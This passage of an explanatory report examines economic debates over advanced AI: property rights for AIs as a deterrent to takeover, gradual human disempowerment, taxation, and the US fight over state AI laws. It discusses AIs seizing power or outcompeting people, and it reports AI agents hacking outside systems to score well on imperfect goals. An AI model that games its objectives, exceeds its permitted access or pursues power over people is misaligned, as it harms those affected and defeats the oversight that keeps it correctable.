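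Suppose legal rights let the two sides trade, and many small deals over the years add 2 to the value of peace for each. Peace is then worth 5, more than the 4 from a surprise attack. But if one side expects the other to attack, it should still attack first, so rights make peace possible without guaranteeing it. A right not to suffer needless harm, like the one many animals have, would do little because it gives the AI nothing to trade. Salib and Goldstein admit that their proposal is not a complete solution and that the law may also have to impose duties on AIs.

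In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi also argues that even an AI that cares only about paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips, which is less risky than a revolution. He adds that companies would have to build AIs that want to repay the cost of their training, since an AI with the right to its own wages could keep the money. In episode 48 of AXRP (2026), he argues that AIs with property would hesitate to rob or kill people because doing so would make everyone's property less secure, including their own.

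Assadi concedes that this argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gain by switching to a different rule about whose property is safe. They could, for instance, respect one another's property but not humans' property. European settlers in North America did much the same, enforcing property rights among themselves while taking land from Indigenous people. The argument is stronger if human and AI property are so entangled, through loans and shared companies, that nobody could take one without damaging the other.

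### Losing power without a war

Rights for AIs might prevent a violent takeover but make a peaceful one easier. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs take over these roles, people lose much of their bargaining power, even if no AI breaks a law. The losses reinforce one another. For instance, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying a government that no longer depends on taxes from wages. Rulers who don't much need their people's labor can still be generous, as in Qatar, but their people have less power to object if the generosity ends.

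Katja Grace of AI Impacts connects this to jobs in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026). She thinks companies will build AIs that are better than people at everything and that pursue their own goals, which will be the wrong ones. Such AIs could kill everyone at once, but they could also win in ordinary ways, by outcompeting people as workers, investors, politicians and persuaders. She finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well in politics. She compares asking whether someone fears unemployment or extinction more to asking whether people wear seatbelts to avoid going through the windshield or to avoid dying.

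The best objection is that people can live on income from capital. A retired person with savings is not in danger just because nobody would hire them. Grace also accepts that unemployment alone would cause upheaval but probably not extinction.

Suppose people start with 90 percent of all capital and AIs with 10 percent. Capital earns 10 percent a year. People spend half their returns and reinvest the rest, while AIs reinvest everything.

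| | Today | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's wealth, compared with today | 1 | 11 times | 132 times |
| People's share of all wealth | 90% | 47% | 8% |

People become enormously richer while their share of the economy shrinks to almost nothing. If AIs keep respecting property, this could be a very good outcome. But an AI majority could use its wealth to change the law, and people would then depend on its goodwill. The capital income objection, that people without jobs could survive on income from what they own, therefore holds only as long as somebody enforces human ownership.

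In Grace's argument, mass unemployment is relevant to extinction risk only as evidence that AIs have become as capable as she expects. It would be weak evidence about whether they have the wrong goals.

### Acemoglu and Gans on distorted intelligence

Daron Acemoglu fears powerful AI for different reasons. *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (Acemoglu, 2026) responds to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside systems. In October, Acemoglu posted questions about AI on Twitter, and the economist Joshua Gans answered each one. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints the questions and answers.

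Acemoglu thinks that "distorted intelligence" explains the hacking better than superintelligence does. Developers train agents to score well on measures that never fully capture what people want, so the agents find unauthorized ways to score well. He points out that nobody calls it intelligence when plants and insects pursue goals on their own. He describes current AI as a "brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to fail as people demand more of it. He would confine AI to safe uses, an approach Gans compares to how people handle dangerous pathogens.

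Gans replies that an AI can be both distorted and superintelligent, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips. He also objects that rules walling off AI would stop people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few, and that under such rules the public might never have heard of chatbots. He would rather let people use AI and correct the harm afterwards, and he is optimistic because societies have learned to manage people "with all their distortions". He admits he is biased because Acemoglu's rules would probably have banned his own startup.

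The comparison with people is weaker than Gans suggests. A dishonest employee cannot make a million copies of themselves, and most people are roughly as capable as the police and auditors who watch them. But the hacking incidents partly support him, because people survived and learned from them.

They also disagree because their growth forecasts differ. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.55 percent over the next decade. If he is right, confining AI would sacrifice little growth. People who forecast much faster growth would expect to lose far more by confining it.

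Acemoglu also worries about who controls AI and asks whose goals it should follow, since the interests of AI company leaders differ from those of American workers or people in poor countries. Gans agrees that this matters, because people at the companies choose the goals that models are trained to pursue. Acemoglu wants democratic institutions to decide AI's direction and does not trust competition between companies, or between the United States and China, to steer it well. He warned in the abstract of his earlier paper *Harms of AI*, reproduced by The Living Library, that promoting competition might not be enough.

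Acemoglu's two fears call for conflicting policies. Open-weight models take power away from the leading companies, but no government can confine a model that is already on millions of computers. Licensing a few trusted companies makes confinement easier but gives those companies more power. Cowen raised part of this problem when he asked Acemoglu whether open-source models undercut the worry about centralization (Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)*, 2026).

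### Markets and the first serious error

Each of these disputes combines a question about how markets work with a question about whether people could recover from the first serious error.

| Dispute | About markets | About the first serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky | Do rivals stay close behind the leader? | Would the first AI to attempt a takeover fail? |
| Liability | Can companies pay large enough damages? | Do near misses come before a catastrophe? |
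| Rights for AIs | Do AIs gain more from trade than from seizure? | Could people withdraw the rights if they proved dangerous? |
| Capital income | Do people own enough to live on? | Could people still defend their property after losing most economic power? |
| Acemoglu and Gans | Does competition limit the power of AI companies? | Can people repair the harm afterwards? |

Economists can gather evidence on most of the market questions, such as how many months separate the leading companies and how quickly discoveries leak. The other questions are harder, because recovering from small failures doesn't show that people could recover from large ones.

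Someone could therefore accept everything Hanson believes about markets and still reject Gans's policy. Suppose one in a hundred serious AI errors cannot be undone. If people let errors happen and correct them afterwards, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one of the first twenty will be irreversible. Gans's approach works well if people learn enough from each error to make the next one much less likely or less severe, but the arrival of a more capable AI every few months could cancel out that learning.

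## How these traditions have entered AI policy

Gans would let people use AI and correct the harm afterwards. For over a decade, free-market think tanks have urged American lawmakers to adopt much the same rule, which they call permissionless innovation. Economists who worry about workers have tried to influence policy through tax proposals, open letters and jobs at AI companies.

It is hard to tell how much difference any of these ideas made, because politicians and companies often wanted the same policies for their own reasons. The best evidence of influence is a text that lawmakers used or a person who took the idea into government.

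### Permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation*, a book for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, the policy analyst Adam Thierer (2016) argues that new technology should be legal by default and that anyone who wants to stop an experiment in advance should have to justify it. He opposes the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the inventor.

The book opens with a quotation from Hayek, and its main argument resembles his. People learn what a technology is good for by trying it, so a regulator who decides in advance decides before the relevant knowledge exists. Thierer applied the rule to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), citing the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's point that people who must know how everything will turn out can never do anything. Acemoglu has written that Hayek's critique of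 planning has supported objections to all kinds of regulation for decades.

Thierer allows exceptions, but he describes them in two conflicting ways. He accepts that precaution may be necessary if a rigorous benefit-cost analysis supports it. He also writes that policymakers should not restrict a technology without clear evidence of actual harm. A benefit-cost analysis can include a 1 percent chance of extinction, as Charles Jones's does, and may justify large costs to reduce it. Requiring evidence of actual harm would exclude that risk until the harm had occurred and could no longer be prevented.

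### Andreessen and the lump of labor

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used the old argument about machinery against AI regulation in a 2023 essay on the firm's website. He blamed fear of mass unemployment on the lump of labor fallacy. He recommended a chapter by Henry Hazlitt, a journalist who popularized Austrian ideas, and the French economist Frédéric Bastiat's satire in which candlemakers ask the government to block out the sun.

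Andreessen also argues that if AI could do all human work, prices would fall almost to zero and entrepreneurs would then hire as many people and AIs as they could to meet new demand. Like McCulloch's theory, his argument explains why there would be more work to do, but not what people would earn if machines could do the new work for less.

His answer to fears of extinction does not draw on economics. He calls the idea a category error, arguing that AI is not alive and so has no goals. But AI agents did not need to be alive to hack outside systems in 2026.

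He also borrows the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers, who both supported Prohibition, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers for profit. Andreessen suspects that many people who warn about AI are bootleggers because they are paid to do so. By the same test, his firm is a bootlegger for deregulation because it invests in AI startups. In 2025 the firm also helped start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. These financial interests don't make his arguments wrong, but they make it hard to separate the influence of Hazlitt and Bastiat from that of money.

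### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In a 2024 paper for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Thierer proposed that Congress adopt a "learning period" moratorium on new AI rules. The moratorium would have blocked any general AI regulator, licensing schemes, "open-ended algorithmic liability" and state rules that interfered with a national market. He argued that this would give small companies room to grow and policymakers time to find out which problems were real. He modeled the proposal partly on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which limited taxes on internet access and online commerce.

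Libertarians can differ widely on AI liability. Hanson relies on large damages for near misses to keep AI companies careful, but the ban on open-ended liability in Thierer's moratorium might have prevented courts from awarding them.

Thierer (2024) presented the idea of a learning period moratorium to Congress's Joint Economic Committee that June. On April 3, 2025, he sent the proposal to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. In May, the same committee released a budget text that would bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. According to R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, Thierer testified for the moratorium the week the House passed the bill. He warned that American companies could be squeezed between overzealous European regulation and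 excessive state rules.

AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) and Tech Policy Press's *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* credit Thierer with the idea of a moratorium. But in an interview quoted in R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, he said he had written none of the language before Congress.

Lawmakers also had other reasons to want a moratorium. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, said that regulating like Europe or California would make America less competitive with China. According to Lawfare, Senator Ted Cruz, who championed the moratorium, had praised the Clinton administration's light regulation of the early internet in a 2024 article with former senator Phil Gramm. Thierer's submission to the committee quotes Andreessen Horowitz's claim that startups cannot afford to comply with many different state laws.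 Thierer probably influenced the form of the policy more than lawmakers' desire for it.

Party interest does not explain all of the support for the moratorium. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 but backed the moratorium a year later. He thought a patchwork of state rules would leave consumers worse off.

More than 140 organizations, including universities and labor unions, signed a letter against the proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) wrote that a few massive AI companies seemed to be taking over the economy. Senators tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years, but on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* points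 out that state laws had given policymakers early models for regulating new technology.

A Hayekian can also argue against the moratorium, because fifty states that try different rules can discover things that no single legislature knows. Thierer answers that companies sell nationwide, so one state's rules can affect everybody. His answer is persuasive for rules about how a company builds a model, but much less so for rules about how a local landlord or hospital may use one.

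### Dean Ball and the White House

Dean Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in April 2025. He was the main staff drafter of *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July, and he left the following month.

The plan calls for removing red tape and directs federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend AI money. But it also calls for government tests of advanced models for national security risks, research on understanding and controlling AI, and a federal center to study AI's effects on work. A strict believer in permissionless innovation might reject some of this, so one could not have predicted the plan from Ball's background alone.

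The White House also had AI advisers from venture capital. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, led AI policy, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, was a senior adviser. Ball, who was trained in this tradition, helped to write policy, but his colleagues from venture capital could have wanted the same deregulation without being influenced by Hayek.

### The fight over state laws since 2025

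Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025, as reported by Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The administration then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the main steps:

- On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
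- On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the original. The suits may have contributed to the change, but Polis had been worried about the law since the day he signed it.

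In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. The draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is much narrower than the moratorium.

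| | Rules it would block | Rules it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Thierer's 2024 proposal | New federal and state AI rules, including licensing | Existing law, and state authority in areas such as insurance and education |
| House bill of May 2025 | State and local AI laws, for ten years | General laws on privacy, fraud and consumer protection |
| FRONTIER Act of 2026 | New duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | General law, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and state purchasing |

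In November, Trahan went further by calling for "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they protected people more than the federal law. This is nearly the opposite of a moratorium, because it sets a minimum level of regulation, whereas Thierer wanted a maximum. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Athena Smith (2026) think Democratic control could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

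### The June 2026 restrictions on new models

Three months after asking for a minimally burdensome standard, the administration imposed some of the strongest limits yet on American AI companies. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

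The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the restrictions would pass the benefit-cost test that Thierer requires.

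His original moratorium was meant to prevent federal licensing as well as state rules. The House bill dropped the ban on federal licensing, so it would not have stopped the Commerce Department even if the Senate had passed it.

Libertarians who want a very small state usually still want it to provide national defense. An official could therefore support permissionless innovation for most software but make an exception for a model that threatened national security. That exception could cover the most important cases, because the most capable models are likely to have both the largest economic benefits and the largest security risks.

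### Javier Milei's Argentina

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, is probably the best-known head of government who identifies with the Austrian school of economics. At Davos in January 2024, he argued that markets cannot fail when exchange is voluntary. Most neoclassical economists would disagree, because they treat pollution and similar harms to third parties as market failures.

Milei's belief in Austrian economics is well documented, but its effect on his AI policy is much less clear. His government has courted AI companies with light regulation and with tax breaks for large investments, and in October 2025 OpenAI and the company Sur Energy announced plans for a data center project in Argentina worth up to $25 billion. These policies fit his beliefs, but Argentina badly needs foreign investment, so a president with no interest in Rothbard might have made the same offer. His security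 ministry also created a unit in 2024 to predict crimes with AI, which fits poorly with his opposition to state power.

### AI that complements workers

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want governments to influence the kind of AI that companies build. Their 2023 policy memo, *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*, argues that AI could give workers better information and new tasks, but that companies put too much effort into replacing them. In the task model's terms, they want more reinstatement and less displacement.

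Their most important economic proposal is to tax machines and labor at more equal rates. They also propose public funding for research on AI that complements workers, stronger limits on surveillance at work, and a government center of AI expertise that could advise public schools and health programs on which tools to adopt.

Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that American taxes took more than 25 percent of the return to labor but only about 5 percent of the return to equipment and software. This gap can make a machine profitable even when it costs more than a worker before tax. Suppose a firm can pay $100 for a worker, of which $25 is tax, or $95 for a machine, of which $5 is tax. The firm saves $5 by choosing the machine, but the economy uses $90 worth of resources to replace someone who would have done the work for $75.

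Raising taxes on machines could also hurt workers. In the ten-task economy described earlier, the same invention cut pay by 12 percent when the number of machines was fixed and raised it by 15 percent when investors could add more. A tax that discourages investment pushes the economy toward the pay cut. Cutting taxes on labor avoids this problem, but the government has to replace the lost revenue.

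Congress has since moved in the other direction. The 2025 budget law, from which the Senate removed the AI moratorium, permanently lets firms deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. Business groups had wanted this tax cut long before ChatGPT, so its passage does not show that Congress was persuaded by an argument about AI.

The language of complementing workers has spread much further than the proposals. Even *America's AI Action Plan* promises that AI will complement Americans' work, not replace it. Such a promise is weak evidence of Acemoglu's influence without a tax change or research budget to support it.

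### Taxes when wages shrink

Governments depend heavily on taxes on wages, which AI could make a smaller part of the economy. For example, a government that takes 25 percent of labor income and 10 percent of capital income collects 19 percent of GDP when the labor share is 60 percent. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the labor share falls to 45.2 percent, and the same government would collect 16.8 percent of GDP. Because GDP is also 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, the government would still collect 17 percent more money. But compensating office workers for their losses would cost about 9 percent of GDP, far more than the added revenue.

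In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favor taxes on consumption for the period when AI is replacing workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. A consumption tax reaches people who live on capital income when they spend it, and it discourages investment less than a tax on machines would.

Consumption taxes would raise too little revenue if AI systems came to use most of the economy's output themselves, for example to build more AI. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood treat setting this tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock.

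Suppose the value of all AI systems would grow by 10 percent a year without taxes. A yearly tax of 8 percent of their value leaves 2 percent growth, while a tax of 2 percent leaves 8 percent growth. The higher tax brings in four times as much at first, but after about 24 years the lower tax brings in more each year. The best rate therefore depends on how much people care about the future, which also mattered in Jones's models of extinction.

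Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that the government might take 3 percent of the revenue from AI models, and said this would be against his own economic interest. That October, the company published a list of possible policies that drew on Korinek and Lockwood's work and included taxes on AI use. A 3 percent tax would raise far too little for the extreme scenario, because it could fund transfers of 9 percent of GDP only if AI companies' revenue were three times GDP.

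Korinek is now on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, which also published his scenarios for 2030. This is good evidence that economists influence what AI companies say about policy, but weaker evidence that they influence governments. Companies may also have their own reasons for listening. For example, a company that expects public anger over lost jobs might prefer to propose a small tax before someone else proposes a large one.

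### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, Korinek released a statement on AI and the economy with three other economists: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organization that tests AI models. The announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), reported more than 200 signers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later there were almost 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

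The statement has only four sentences:

1. AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years.
2. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster.
3. The risks could include large-scale job displacement, and the opportunities could include major gains in living standards.
4. Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI toward complementing humans and benefiting society.

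The signers disagree on many other issues. Joseph Stiglitz and Paul Krugman, who favor active government, signed along with Tyler Cowen, Alex Tabarrok and the conservative historian Niall Ferguson. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare for AI's economic impact is closing fast* also names Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, among the signers. MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) confirms that the center's three directors, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, signed too.

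Some signers work for companies that the guardrails might affect. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) mentions executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Lichtenberg's *We are driving in the fog* (2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and that the statement is not a policy platform.

The statement proposes no tax, benefit or regulator, and Axios attributes the broad agreement to this vagueness. The organizers would probably have lost many signers if they had listed policies, since the survey described earlier found that even economists who want governments to act disagree about universal basic income and other measures. But the statement's influence on law is limited because it contains nothing that could go into a bill, unlike the list of things to ban that Thierer gave Congress.

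The word "steer" caused the most trouble. Acemoglu has said that he could not sign the first version, that he helped revise it, and that he especially agreed with the ending. In Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, Noah Smith guesses that Acemoglu made the ending a condition of signing. That is possible, but the phrase could also have come from Brynjolfsson, one of the organizers, who says in the announcement that AI should complement people and not simply imitate them.

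### The case for doing nothing

Smith refused to sign because he did not want to endorse policies that the organizers had not yet specified. He also thinks nobody can steer AI in this way. Inventors rarely know whether their invention will replace workers or help them. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power, and Geoffrey Hinton was wrong about radiologists. Smith expects a panel of experts to do no better, so its decisions would reward and punish inventors at random. The economist David Henderson, in *This is something*, thinks steering sounds a lot like government control. He was more disappointed to see Tabarrok's name on the list than Cowen's.

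This is Hayek's knowledge problem applied to research policy. It is a strong objection to a committee that picks which AI projects to fund, but a much weaker one to equal taxes on machines and labor, because officials can set those taxes without knowing what an invention will do. A government can also pay for a result without choosing the method. On a Cato Institute podcast, host Ryan Bourne suggested that advance orders for mRNA vaccines were a successful case of steering, and John Cochrane agreed that it was a great one. A health service could similarly promise to buy AI tools that let nurses treat more conditions safely.

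Cochrane mainly objects that the signers skipped a step they teach their own students. Economists normally presume that markets work, so someone who wants regulation should identify a market failure, show that the regulation would fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail. He fears that a regulator who had to approve every model would use that power to censor what chatbots say. He also thinks governments can respond to job losses as they happen, although he accepts that wages may be a long-run concern even if jobs are not.

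*Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, a post on the blog geekway, rewrites the statement along these lines. It replaces the call to steer AI with a call for leaders to build the ability to respond quickly to whatever problems appear. This would be a reasonable compromise on jobs, but it also requires governments to act now, because a country cannot quickly pay benefits to millions of displaced workers unless it has already decided who qualifies and how to reach them.

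*We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, the reply from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), rejects even that much preparation until there is clear evidence of widespread harm. Basharzad cites Hayek's Nobel lecture, which quoted Alfred Marshall's warning that social scientists should fear popular approval. He writes that economists should become more skeptical when everyone agrees that governments must act. That is sensible advice, but the agreement here covered only four vague sentences.

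Basharzad also argues that bad policy hurts young workers more than AI does. More than a million people aged 16 to 24 in the United Kingdom are not working, studying or training. He blames higher payroll taxes, large increases in the minimum wage and generous sickness benefits. These policies may well be important, but they do not rule out AI as a cause. Austrian economists themselves argue that minimum wages helped ordering kiosks replace counter staff. If they are right, making young people more expensive to hire would also make AI replace them faster.

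Like Cochrane, Basharzad asks where the market failure is, which is a difficult question for jobs. A translator who loses customers to a cheaper machine suffers a real loss, but the market has not failed in the economists' sense, because the customers gain and the machine's owner has not imposed a hidden cost on anyone. Acemoglu can point to the tax system's bias toward machines, though that is a failure of government. Other economists would help the translator out of fairness, whether or not the market had failed.

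The usual economic framework gives a stronger case for government action on extinction than on jobs, provided the risk is real. A company that takes a small risk of causing extinction receives the profit if things go well, but nearly everyone who would die if they go badly has no share in that profit. Their risk of death is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, and externalities are the standard textbook reason for regulation. The statement warned only about displacement, however, so its critics did not have to answer this argument.
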